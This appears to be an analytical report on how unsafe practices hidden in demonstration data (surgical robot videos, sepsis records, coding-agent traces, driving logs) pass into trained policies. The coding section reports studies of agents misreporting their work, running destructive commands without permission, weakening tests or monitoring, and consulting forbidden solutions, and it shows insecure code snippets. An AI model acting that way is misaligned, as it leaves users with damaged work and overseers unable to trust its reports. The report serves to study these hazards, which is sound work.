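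Pushing the needle off its curve is more worrying. A surgical needle is curved, so the surgeon should rotate it through the tissue. Some surgeons pushed it sideways instead, which can tear living tissue but did no comparable harm to a piece of fabric. Reviewers marked errors in half of the pushes during stitching, but they couldn't reliably separate sideways pushes from repeated attempts, so the data don't give a rate for sideways pushes alone.

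Skilled operators made errors too. Hutchinson and colleagues also looked for procedural errors, meaning gestures that depart from the standard order. Surgeons who described themselves as experts, with over 100 hours of robotic surgery, made at least one such error in 6 of 10 stitching trials and 6 of 9 needle-passing trials. Across both tasks, that is 63% of trials, compared with 47% for novices and 39% for the intermediate group.

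The experts weren't necessarily less safe. One of them repeatedly used an unusual sequence that Hutchinson and colleagues judged harmless, and with only eight surgeons, one person's style can shift the figures noticeably. The novices' departures followed no pattern. A program that flags every departure from the textbook order would mix personal style with unsafe practice.

Erroneous gestures also tended to take longer, so keeping only the quickest demonstrations would remove some of the fumbling. But it could also favour surgeons who skip the critical view, because they finish sooner by spending less time clearing the area around the duct and artery. In Jin and colleagues' videos, this clearing was the longest phase of the operation, typically taking nearly 8 of 21 minutes when there was little inflammation.

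### What surgical robots learn from

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that learned the clipping and cutting part of gallbladder removal by imitation. One policy outputs the next step or a correction in words, such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a second policy turns the words into movement. In the test, the robot succeeded without human help on all eight pig gallbladders, none of which it had seen before.

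*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes training data made up of about 18,000 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, with some 20 hours of video and instrument movements. The demonstrators were two research assistants who had no clinical role and were trained by a surgical resident. One of the assistants recorded about 94% of the demonstrations. If that person had an unsafe habit, such as placing clips too close to the wrong structure, it would appear throughout nearly the whole dataset.

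The team exposed the critical view before recording began, so no demonstration in this dataset lacks it. They also excluded about 10% of the organs for abnormal anatomy, keeping only those with two separable tubes. This was sensible for collecting clean examples, but it left out the situation in which a surgeon should refuse to cut. The policy was trained on thousands of examples of clipping and cutting a well-exposed tube, but none of stopping because the view was poor. Its success on eight similar organs can't show what it would do with a poor view.

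The recording method also made some kinds of harm impossible to see. The demonstrators usually practised with clips that didn't lock and didn't fully close their scissors, so that they could reuse each organ. The team later edited the movement data to show the scissors closing. A badly placed cut would therefore have left no damage in most of the recordings.

Hansen and colleagues checked that every demonstration was complete and correctly executed, looked for sudden jumps in movement, and reviewed the shortest and longest examples. They describe no separate score for unsafe technique. About 5,000 of the demonstrations start from a deliberately bad position and show the recovery, which teaches the policy to correct visible mistakes. One video on the *SRT-H* project page shows the clip applier wrongly targeting both tubes before the language policy redirects it to one. The team counted such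 corrections separately from success, so a run could include a mistake like this and still succeed. Eight successes in eight runs are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence.

Newer datasets include far more real surgery. *Open-H-Embodiment* (Nelson, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines 780 hours of recordings from more than 50 institutions, compared with about 3 hours in JIGSAWS. Of those 780 hours, 499 are operations on human patients, nearly all performed with one manufacturer's robot, the Versius. Each contribution includes a note on the operators' skill, which ranges from expert surgeon to machine-learning researcher.

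The demonstrations are mostly successful, and Nelson and colleagues call for more recordings of failures. One contributed set of failures, by non-experts in a simulator, lasts about ten minutes. The labels for the clinical videos mark things like the phase of the operation, the instruments and the anatomy. The dataset includes 79 hours of gallbladder removals on the Versius, but Nelson and colleagues don't report a score for the critical view. To score it, an auditor would first have to find the moment before each cut, and the automatic phase labels for these videos are right only about 65% of the time.

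Nelson and colleagues trained a policy called GR00T-H on 601 hours of the data. Clinical Versius recordings make up about 81% of those hours, but the team limited them to 20% of the training steps. An audit that counts files would therefore misjudge how often a habit appears in training. A habit found only in the Versius recordings would appear about a quarter as often in training as in the files, and one found only in the smaller datasets would appear about four times as often.

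GR00T-H completed a full suturing sequence on a silicone pad in 5 of 20 attempts, while three other policies never did. On pork belly, it completed 64% of individual steps but only 20–30% of cutting steps. These figures measure whether the robot finished the sequence or step. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the policy can't detect tearing tissue, and they haven't tested it on living tissue.

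Other developers are using more data sources and attempting more tasks. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) evaluates policies that assist a surgeon by following the suture, and *SurgVIL* (2026) uses open-source surgical videos to train robots. Public videos do not reliably show good technique. In *Are YouTube Videos a Reliable Training Method for Safe Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy?*, consultants reviewed the 30 top-ranked gallbladder videos and judged that 21 showed a proper critical view, so the other nine would need checking before anyone copied them.

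### Sepsis doses and missing reasons

Treatment records often list a dose without the reason for it, whereas surgical video at least shows what the surgeon could see. The best-known example in machine learning is the treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat the falling blood pressure it causes with fluid through a drip and vasopressors, drugs that tighten blood vessels.

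The AI Clinician, which researchers at Imperial College London published in 2018, learned from old hospital records to recommend doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. It used reinforcement learning, so it learned from whether patients survived as well as from what doctors did. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the training data covered 17,083 intensive-care patients, with each stay split into four-hour blocks and each block assigned to one of 750 patient states.

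*Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* recounts that the original result attracted attention because patients died less often when their doctors' doses matched the system's suggestions. But the doses only happened to match, perhaps more often for patients who were less ill and needed simpler treatment. The comparison therefore can't show that following the system's advice would have saved lives.

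Later work has examined narrower questions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's suggestions affect prescribing, but did not test whether patients do better. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* compared several newer policies with doctors' recorded choices. The doctors gave no vasopressor about 85% of the time and neither treatment about 25% of the time. Every learned policy chose neither treatment less often than the doctors did.

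The study suggests that the doctors' sparing use of vasopressors probably reflects a standard practice of giving several litres of fluid first. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, a 2020 paper on accountability that uses the AI Clinician as its example, notes that experts still debate the balance between fluids and vasopressors. When nearly every doctor makes the same choice, its frequency doesn't show whether it is good medicine or a shared bad habit.

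Individual exceptions are just as hard to interpret. Suppose two patients fall into the same state, out of the 750, and both receive very little fluid. One doctor has heard fluid in the patient's lungs and is right to hold back, while the other habitually gives too little. If the recorded variables omit what the first doctor heard, neither the policy nor an auditor can distinguish the two decisions.

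Outcomes are only a limited guide to which practices were unsafe. Bile duct injuries are so rare that most unsafe operations don't cause one. More than 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, but many of them would have died under any treatment. Doctors also treat the sickest patients most aggressively, so a death can follow either a dangerous dose or a justified last resort.

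## What unsafe practices do coding traces contain?

Developers usually judge a coding task by running tests, which are short programs that check whether the code gives the expected results. Tests cover only what the people who wrote them thought to check, so unsafe code can pass all of them. When it does, the results won't show that the work is a bad example.

A coding trace is the sequence of edits, commands, test runs and messages that led to the finished code. *AgentLogs* (2026) is a dataset of 635,886 sessions by coding agents, AI systems that edit files and run commands. It pairs each session's log with the pull request, the set of changes the agent submitted for approval. Unlike the pull request, the log also shows which files the agent read and which commands it ran.

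Some hazards appear only in the trace. If a developer deletes a folder of customer files without a backup, the finished code may look fine. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in agents' work, 818 of 4,461 unsafe runs left no evidence of the hazard in the delivered result. The agent completed the task in 810 of those runs.

People working alone mostly leave commits, which are saved sets of changes that omit the commands and failed attempts in between. Most public collections of full traces come from models. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) lists eight that contain no human prompts. Its own dataset includes both human and agent work, from almost 18,000 sessions that developers agreed to share, and attributes each committed line to the person or the agent. People wrote all the committed code in 25% of sessions, and agents wrote virtually all of it in 41%. Companies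 hold far more sessions. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues) analysed a sample of 13 million GitHub Copilot sessions from June 2026.

Behaviour cloning can copy steps taken by people or by models. If the steps came from an older model, the new policy may still learn human habits, because the older model learned from human code.

### Shortcuts that pass the tests

| Shortcut | Example | Why the task counts as done | What can go wrong later |
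| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Building a database query by joining strings | `"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE name = '" + name + "'"` | The search finds the right orders for ordinary names | Someone types text that the database runs as a command |
| Switching off certificate checks "for now" | `requests.get(url, verify=False)` | The connection error goes away and the data arrives | An impostor can read or change the data |
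| Leaving a password in a file | `connect(user="admin", password="example")` | The program logs in | Anyone who can read the file can log in too |
| Deleting without a backup | `rm -r old_uploads/` | The disk has free space again | Somebody needs the files next month |
| Weakening a test | `assert total == 107.50` becomes `assert total > 0` | Every test passes | Customers get wrong bills |

Whether a coding practice is unsafe depends on the circumstances. Building a query by joining strings is harmless if the program itself supplies every part. A developer may safely delete files that a program can regenerate, and should change a test whose expected value was wrong. The trace may help an auditor judge by showing whether the developer looked inside a folder before deleting it, or recalculated the expected value before changing a test.

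### How often they occur

Leaked credentials are the best counted of these hazards, because scanners can recognise many keys and passwords by their format. According to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), developers added 28.65 million new secrets to public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Commits grew by 43%, to about 1.94 billion, so the number of secrets per commit fell slightly.

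About 1.5% of all public commits leaked a secret, compared with 3.2% of those made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GitGuardian cautions that people still choose which changes to accept. The two groups of commits may also differ in size and in the kind of project.

Over 64% of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian had confirmed as working in 2022 still worked in January 2026, which suggests that most owners hadn't noticed the leak or hadn't suffered enough to act. The company also found that popular setup guides for MCP, a standard for connecting AI models to other software, often recommend putting keys directly into configuration files, so a developer who leaks a key this way may have been following instructions.

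To find other flaws, Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for known unsafe patterns, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new security warnings.

| Who wrote the committed code | New warnings per 1,000 added lines |
| --- | --- |
| People only | 0.12 |
| People and agents | 0.15 |
| Agents, at least 99% of it | 0.47 |

The warnings included SQL injection, the danger in the joined query above. Semgrep raised about one new warning per 8,300 lines when people wrote all the code, and one per 2,100 when agents wrote nearly all of it. Agents may not have caused the whole difference, because developers who have them write nearly all the code may be building different software or checking it less.

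These rates cover all code, and most lines never touch a database. Even at 0.12 per 1,000, developers could be joining strings in a large share of the queries they write.

Recorded sessions show some of what happens between commits. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, used a language model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. They found 16,118 episodes, and human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample of 200. The agent misreported the state of its work in about 23% of the episodes. In some of the more severe cases, agents ran destructive commands without permission. However, the method largely excludes latent hazards, because it counts an unsafe deletion only if the developer noticed and complained.

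Weakening checks seems to be uncommon, though the rate depends on the definition. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports severe cases of agents weakening monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of SWE-chat sessions. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) covers a narrower behavior, tampering with tests. Of the 8,868 baseline runs in which agents met a fault, agents put substitute code into existing tests in five and removed a check in none. Those counts exclude tests the agent had written itself, which are probably easier to weaken unnoticed.

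### Live credentials in training data

Leaked credentials also reach the data that developers use to train language models. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of the December 2024 release of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The scanner counted a credential as live only if it logged in to its service. It found 11,908 live credentials on 2.76 million of the 2.67 billion pages, or about 0.1%. One key appeared 57,029 times.

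Counting only live keys understates how often the data demonstrate writing secrets into code. Although a key's owner cares a great deal whether it is live, this makes no difference to a policy. Leon points out that a cancelled or made-up key is just as much an example of the practice, and the archive contains far more of those.

The same company, Truffle Security, later ran a much larger scan, which covered public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where developers share training data. In *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets*, Ayrey reports 221,303 live credentials in 6,003 datasets. About 44% of the credentials were in more than one dataset. One key that somebody had pasted into a ChatGPT conversation ended up in 1,131 datasets because people kept copying and republishing the chat log. If a policy is trained on several of these datasets, one person's mistake could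 appear in its training data many times.

Coding traces can leak secrets too, because people paste keys into agent sessions. Baumann and colleagues remove credentials before releasing their data, which protects the owners. But if the tool replaces only the password and keeps the rest of the line, the trace still demonstrates putting a password in a file.

### Do models reproduce these practices?

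Researchers have known for years that models write vulnerable code. In *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021) gave GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool, 89 programming scenarios in which a known type of weakness could arise. About 40% of the 1,689 programs it wrote were vulnerable.

Current agents are far better at making software work, but much of their code is still insecure on tasks where people have introduced vulnerabilities before. The SusVibes benchmark consists of 186 features from real Python projects, each of which a human developer originally wrote with a vulnerability. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol produced a working feature in 84.4% of these tasks but a working and secure one in only 21.5%. About three quarters of its working solutions were therefore vulnerable.

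The same group built a larger set of tasks from past security fixes and collected 2,450 working solutions from two other models. Of these, 1,815 (74%) were vulnerable.

In each of these tasks, somebody had already made a mistake, so the figures are closer to within-situation rates than overall rates. They don't show that three quarters of all agent-written code is vulnerable, or that models have got worse since 2021. We also can't tell from them whether a model is worse than a typical developer, because the tasks were selected so that the original human code was always vulnerable. These tasks are still more useful for an audit than most planted faults, because the vulnerabilities arose naturally and models often reintroduce them in the same places.

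### Copied flaws and missing instructions

An agent might build a query by joining strings because it learned the pattern in training, because it is following code already in the project, or because nobody mentioned security in the request. It helps to separate these causes because their remedies differ.

Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, isolated the effect of existing code. They removed a security-critical passage from real C and C++ projects and asked agents to fill the gap. Each of the 20 tasks had two versions with the same request. Similar code elsewhere in the project was secure in one version, for example because it checked that data fitted into the available memory, and insecure in the other.

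All five models wrote secure code less often in the insecure version, by 35.4 percentage points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 91% to 42%. The problem also affected newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Because the request stayed the same, missing instructions can't explain the gap.

The effect was much smaller when agents didn't need the existing code. In 96 tasks, agents wrote a new web application beside unrelated ones. Compared with having no other applications present, insecure ones lowered the share of results that were both correct and secure by 3.4 percentage points, and secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

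When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own vulnerable code, the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases. When asked to explain the code instead, they attributed the choice in 76.5% of cases to a similar passage elsewhere. These explanations may not give the true cause, but they are consistent with the experiment.

Missing instructions are also part of the problem, but better requests wouldn't be enough to fix it. Telling agents to follow good security practice substantially improved the web applications they wrote with no neighbours, and it narrowed but didn't close the gap in the C and C++ tasks. In *AuraForge*, 74% of working solutions were vulnerable even though the agents had received either a general security reminder or a task-specific hint.

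None of this shows how much of the insecure code that models write comes from their training data. The agents in these experiments copied from a project they could read while working, and Sun and colleagues had edited some of the projects to make the similar code insecure. Leon thinks exposure to hardcoded keys probably contributes to models suggesting them, but notes that later training and the prompt also affect what a model writes. A cleaner test would train the same model with and without the unsafe examples and give both versions the same requests.

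### What happens when developers keep only passing traces

Developers who train on traces commonly keep only those that passed the tests. Like filtering driving clips for success, this leaves in hazards the tests don't cover. If a test checks only that a search for "Smith" returns Smith's orders, both the joined query and a safe one pass.

The filter can even make a hazard more common. Let $h$ be the share of traces with the hazard, $p_h$ the chance that such a trace passes, and $p_s$ the chance that any other trace passes. The hazardous share after filtering is

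$$h' = \frac{h\,p_h}{h\,p_h + (1-h)\,p_s}$$

If a hazard doesn't affect the test results, $p_h$ equals $p_s$ and filtering leaves the hazardous share unchanged. But weakening a test makes it pass. Suppose 10% of traces weaken a test and all of them pass, while half of the others do. Out of every 100 traces, the filter keeps those 10 and 45 others, so the hazardous share rises from 10% to 18%. Switching off certificate checks could have a similar effect, because it turns a failed connection into a working one.

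Agents can also break rules in passing traces. Wang, Zhao and colleagues examined 5,174 SusVibes runs in which the prompt forbade agents to look up the original solution. Agents looked it up anyway in 16% of runs, mostly by searching the project's history. Detecting this requires the trace, because it wouldn't show in the finished code.

Some developers check more than whether a trace passes its tests. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes a set of cybersecurity models, treats a passing result as "necessary but insufficient". It reports that 6% of successful traces were rejected and another 9% were sent for review. The rules look for problems such as access to a project's history and claims that the evidence contradicts, so an unsafe query could still get through. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (2026) describes a stricter filter for agents outside coding, which keeps a trace only if the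 task succeeded and no recorded action broke a written policy. This filter can catch a deletion only if the policy has a rule against it.

Studies of filtering often measure only whether the trained model completes more tasks. For example, *The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports that choosing traces by an evaluator model's score beat random selection by 1.91 benchmark points. That result does not show whether the code was safer.

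Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured both in *SecureVibe*. They trained one version of Qwen 3.5 35B, a mid-sized open model, on traces that had passed functional and security tests. They trained another on a mixture of ordinary and security-focused coding traces, plus exercises in planning for security and writing security tests. The table gives the percentage of new tasks each version completed.

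| Training | PatchEval-Gen: works | PatchEval-Gen: works and secure | AutoBaxBench: works | AutoBaxBench: works and secure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 58.3 | 13.3 | 33.7 | 18.5 |
| Secure traces only | 62.0 | 9.3 | 48.1 | 27.9 |
| Mixture with security exercises | 62.0 | 12.7 | 47.7 | 32.2 |

On PatchEval-Gen, which uses existing projects, training on secure traces produced more working solutions but fewer secure ones. The drop was four tasks in 100, averaged over three runs, which is modest evidence of harm. On AutoBaxBench, where agents build web applications from scratch, the rate of secure solutions rose by more than nine points. Most of that gain came from the model producing more working software. The share of working solutions that were secure rose only from 55% to 58%, though it reached 68% with the security exercises.

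Wang, Peng and colleagues conclude that the model trained on secure traces learned to imitate the steps that made the software work, but not to look for security risks. A safe trace shows a safe solution to one problem, but it may not show why the developer rejected the unsafe one.

*AuraForge* reports a more encouraging result for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. After training on traces that passed both functional and security tests, the model produced working and secure solutions for 5.9% of SusVibes tasks, up from 2.1%. The share of its working solutions that were secure rose from 16% to 21%. Neither study's main comparison includes a model trained on the same tasks with traces selected by functional tests alone, so these comparisons don't show how much the security filter contributed.

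Security tests can also reject secure code. In *AuraForge*, tests written by the projects' own developers rejected 16.7% of secure solutions, mostly because the tests required some detail of the original fix. Model-written tests that checked for the effects of an attack rejected only 2.8%, and both kinds caught over 98% of vulnerable solutions. These rates cover only the vulnerability each task was built around, so a trace could pass and still contain a different, untested hazard.

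Ordinary traces don't come with a known vulnerability to test for. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a survey, describes one group that had to label 500 steps by hand to build a detector, because no labelled collection of agent behaviour existed. A much larger collection has security labels from model judges. These are cheaper than hand labelling, but an auditor would need to check whether the judges overlook the same shortcuts as the agents.

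## How often will a trained policy repeat the practice in the same situations?

If nobody removes an unsafe practice from the training data, the simplest prediction is that the policy will repeat it about as often as people did in the same situation. This follows from the behaviour cloning loss. Suppose drivers roll through the hidden junction a fraction $p$ of the time and stop otherwise, and the policy rolls with probability $q$. The average loss per clip is

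$$-p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

Its derivative with respect to $q$ is zero when $p/q = (1-p)/(1-q)$, which means $q = p$. If 60% of drivers roll, the policy with the lowest loss also rolls 60% of the time. Any other rate, including a safer one, makes the recorded actions less likely and raises the loss.

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2024) gives the general version for data from many experts. With unlimited data and a model that can fit any function, the lowest-loss policy chooses each action with a probability equal to the average of the experts' probabilities. Its expected score is the average of their scores, so it can't beat the best expert. By the same reasoning, it can't do worse than the worst one. Likelihood training alone neither removes the practice nor makes it more common.

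This baseline assumes that the policy can recognise the situation. If the camera image doesn't show the hedge clearly, the policy may learn one rate for all stop signs. In the earlier example, if people rolled only at hidden junctions, that rate is 3%, so the policy would roll far less often at those junctions than people do. The baseline also assumes that every expert is equally likely to supply a given record. In a real driving log, the people who use a junction most often supply most of its clips, so their habits count for more.

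### Favouring the likeliest action

Developers often don't run a policy at the probabilities it learned. They lower its temperature, a setting that controls how strongly it favours its likeliest action. A policy that chooses from a list of actions, such as a language model choosing the next piece of text, gives each action a score $z_a$ and makes its probability proportional to $e^{z_a}$. At temperature $T$, the software first divides every score by $T$. Because $e^{z_a/T} = (e^{z_a})^{1/T}$, this raises each probability to the power $1/T$, after which the software rescales them to add up to 1. With two actions, a practice with probability $p$ ends up with probability

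$$p' = \frac{p^{1/T}}{p^{1/T} + (1-p)^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of 1 changes nothing. As $T$ approaches zero, the policy always takes its likeliest action, which engineers call greedy decoding.

| Within-situation rate in the data | T = 0.5 | T = 0.2 | Greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.01% | below 0.001% | 0% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.002% | 0% |
| 45% | 40% | 27% | 0% |
| 60% | 69% | 88% | 100% |
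| 90% | 98.8% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Sharpening makes a practice rarer in situations where a minority of demonstrations show it and more common where a majority do. The overall rate doesn't appear in the formula, so two datasets with the same overall rate can produce very different policies. For example, two datasets of a million clips could each contain 1,200 rolling stops, an overall rate of 0.12%. In the first, the rolling stops all come from 2,000 clips of hidden junctions, where the rate is 60%. In the second, drivers rolled through 1,200 of 40,000 stop signs, or 3%, with no pattern to where they did it. At a temperature of 0.5, a policy trained on the first dataset would make about 1,385 rolling stops in a million similar stretches of driving, and one trained on the second would make about 38.

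By the same arithmetic, a temperature of 0.5 makes one of the driving hazards described earlier rarer and another more common. If roughly 0.7% of drivers who meet a stopped school bus pass it illegally, the policy will do so about 1 time in 20,000. If 64% of drivers roll through a stop sign, as in the small Chicago count, the policy will do so 76% of the time.

With more than two actions, sharpening can make a practice more frequent even if only a minority of drivers follow it. Suppose 40% of drivers roll, 30% stop briefly and 30% stop and then creep forward for a better view. At a temperature of 0.5, the rolling stop rises to 47%, and greedy decoding chooses it every time. The policy can therefore favor the unsafe action even when most drivers stop safely, because the safe drivers are split between two ways of stopping. An auditor who estimates the effect of sharpening needs to know which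 differences between actions the policy treats as separate choices.

Zhang and colleagues define temperature slightly differently, dividing the probabilities instead of the scores. Their formula gives other values at moderate temperatures, but with either definition the policy picks the most likely action as $T$ approaches zero.

### Mistakes that cancel out

Sharpening can make a policy better than everyone it copied. Zhang and colleagues showed this by training three 50-million-parameter chess models to predict the next move in human games from the website Lichess. One was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both played at a rating of around 1500.

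They attribute this to weak players blundering in different ways. A good move can be the most likely one even if every player often misses it, so favouring the most likely move works like a majority vote. Most of the benefit came from a few positions. For the model trained on players rated up to 1000, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions.

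The third model did no better than the players it had learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. Consistent with this, the moves in common positions were least varied in the data that included the strongest players. The explanation is only a hypothesis, but if it holds elsewhere, trained policies may be more likely to repeat latent hazards. Developers prefer to record competent people, and the mistakes that remain in competent work may be the ones that competent people share.

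In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the effect with simulated experts whose errors they knew exactly. They built a large network of facts about fictional people and places, and gave each expert its own copy with errors. In one setting, each expert had a 20% chance of knowing any given fact. Otherwise, the expert's copy contained a false version, with a person, place or other item swapped for another of the same type. The researchers trained GPT-2, a small language model, on 10 million short paragraphs produced by the experts.

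With 100 experts and greedy decoding, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy stayed close to the experts' level, as the baseline predicts.

A vote can succeed even when about 80 of the 100 experts are wrong about a typical fact, because the 20 who are right all give the same answer, while the others give many different wrong answers. If 21 of the wrong experts gave the same answer, greedy decoding would choose that answer instead.

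The result therefore depends on the experts' errors being independent, and Abreu and colleagues made them so in the simulation by drawing each expert's errors separately. They acknowledge that real non-experts often share misconceptions. A rolling stop at a hidden junction is one such shared error, since drivers learn it from the same empty roads and each save a couple of seconds.

Abreu and colleagues also tested how a model can outperform the experts it learns from without their errors canceling out. If experts write mostly about what they know, the right answer dominates the data on each topic. With enough such experts, the model became almost perfectly accurate even when each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts. In driving data, the same effect could favor the unsafe practice, because the drivers who supply the most clips of a junction may also be the most willing to roll through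 it.

### Mistakes that people share

Besides lowering the temperature, a developer can sharpen a policy by sampling several actions and taking the most common one. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that if a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, a majority vote fails to recover the right one as the number of samples grows. If an unsafe practice makes up 60% of the policy's samples, a vote of three chooses it 65% of the time and a vote of 101 chooses it about 98% of the time. If the practice makes up 10% of samples, a vote of three chooses it 2.8% of the time.

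Voting among separately trained models may not help either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Driving policies trained on the same logs would share the same rolling stops, so a vote among them would probably keep the practice.

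Sharpening can also become permanent if a developer trains a model to agree with its own majority answer. *SIMIT* (2026) analyses this kind of training on one question at a time and finds that it preserves the majority answer even when that answer is wrong. If a model initially gives a particular wrong answer at least 75% of the time and each round uses 32 samples, that answer has at least a 98% chance of surviving ten rounds. Training on many questions together can avoid this, because what the model learns from one question may change its answer to another.

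These results mostly concern exam-style questions. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) studied natural mistakes in professional work, using 546 real bugs from open-source Java projects. It gave seven language models the code before each faulty line and had them continue it. On average, a model's next line was closer to the corrected version in 151 cases, closer to the buggy version in 149, and similar to neither in the rest. GPT-4o, which reproduced the most corrected lines, wrote the exact correction 151 times and the exact historical bug 152 times.

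Guo and colleagues also had the models write several versions and chose the one most similar to the others. This made the output more consistent but didn't significantly reduce the errors, as we would expect if the wrong line was often the model's most likely output. Current models are much stronger, and most of these bugs aren't safety hazards. We also don't know how often each version appeared in the training data, so the counts can't show whether the models repeated the bugs as often as people made them in the same situations. They do show that choosing the most similar version still left naturally occurring bugs in the places where people originally made them.

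### Averaged speeds and paths

Many driving and robot policies output a single number for a quantity such as speed or steering angle, rather than assigning probabilities to a list of actions. Training minimises the squared difference between that number and the recorded one. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) trains a policy to control a car's throttle and steering in this way, then refines it with feedback on traffic rules.

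Squared error has a different effect on a split habit. Suppose 60% of drivers roll through the hidden junction at 4 m/s and 40% stop. A policy that outputs speed $v$ has an average error of

$$0.6\,(v-4)^2 + 0.4\,v^2$$

which is lowest at $v = 0.6 \times 4 = 2.4$ m/s. The policy would cross at 2.4 m/s every time, although no driver demonstrated that speed.

It is hard to say whether this is safer. A car at 2.4 m/s can stop in a shorter distance than one at 4 m/s, but takes 3.3 seconds instead of 2 to cross eight metres of road. The policy also never makes the full stop that 40% of drivers made. An auditor who searched the rollouts for crossings at 4 m/s would find none and might conclude that the policy hadn't learned the habit.

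With averaging, the policy's speed rises in proportion to the share of drivers who rolled, with no threshold at 50%. If only 10% rolled, the policy would creep through at 0.4 m/s every time, so the rare practice would become a small error instead of disappearing. Some developers minimise the absolute difference instead of its square, which yields the median. The median is 4 m/s when 60% of drivers roll and 0 m/s, a full stop, when 10% do. On a two-way split like this one, absolute error therefore gives the same result as greedy decoding.

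An average of several paths can be worse than any of them. If half the drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average path runs into it. *ReCogDrive* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem at a rare junction turn, where expert drivers took several different paths. It argues that imitation leads the model to learn their average, which can be wrong or unsafe.

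They then refined their planner with reinforcement learning in a simulator. The score for staying on the drivable area rose from 95.1 to 97.8 out of 100, while the collision score barely changed, from 98.3 to 98.2. These figures don't show how much of the original trouble came from averaging. The planner was also a diffusion model, which produces an action by refining random noise step by step and can in principle generate each of the experts' paths separately. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports that a basic diffusion policy for driving could express conflicting left and right turns, but could be inconsistent in complex city navigation.

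Averaging may also be less common than the two-speed example suggests. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) compared policies that output a single action with policies that generate a range of actions, across 28 robot benchmarks. The two kinds performed about equally well on most tasks once they used the same network design. Pan and colleagues also looked for separate clusters of actions in states they had picked as ambiguous, such as one where a robot could push a block equally well from either side, and found only one cluster each time. Replacing a sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered success only slightly, from 80% to 76% on the hardest of three tasks.

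One possible reason is that the observation often shows which choice a person has already made. Ten metres before the stop sign, a driver who intends to stop is probably going slower than one who intends to roll through. The policy receives its own speed as an input, so it can continue whichever approach it has begun. Averaging would then matter mainly at the earlier point where the two groups of drivers start to separate. Pan and colleagues studied robot manipulation, though, so an auditor would need to check driving policies directly.

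Sharpening is possible for continuous actions too. Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues (2025), in *KDPE*, had a diffusion policy generate 100 candidate movements at each step and ran the one that most resembled the others. On simulated robot-arm tasks, this succeeded 88.2% of the time, compared with 84.9% for a randomly chosen candidate and 71.6% for the least typical one. Discarding unusual movements helped on these tasks, but at the hidden junction it would tend to discard the full stop, which is the unusual movement there.

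### Whether a policy learns rare practices at all

The argument so far has assumed that the policy learned the practice. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) offers a theory of when a learner needs to fit rare examples. In this theory, data fall into many groups of similar examples, and some groups contribute only one example to the training set. The rest of the training set may not be enough to predict that example's label, so the learner has to memorise the label to be as accurate as possible on similar cases later. It can't identify in advance which of these lone examples are worth memorising, and some of their labels will be wrong.

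In Feldman's numerical example, the training set has 50,000 examples, and a few groups are very common while most are rare. About 17% of the examples are the only ones from their group. A learner that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable. However, when a wrongly labelled example has many similar, correctly labelled examples around it, the learner can work out the right answer from those, so memorising the wrong label is unnecessary and may do harm.

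For latent hazards, the within-situation rate, meaning the share of clips of a situation that contain the unsafe act, distinguishes a rare act from a rare situation. If one driver in a thousand rolls through an ordinary junction without stopping, the other 999 clips train the policy to stop. If the log contains only one clip of an unusual junction and the driver in it rolls through, the within-situation rate is 100% and training favors copying the roll.

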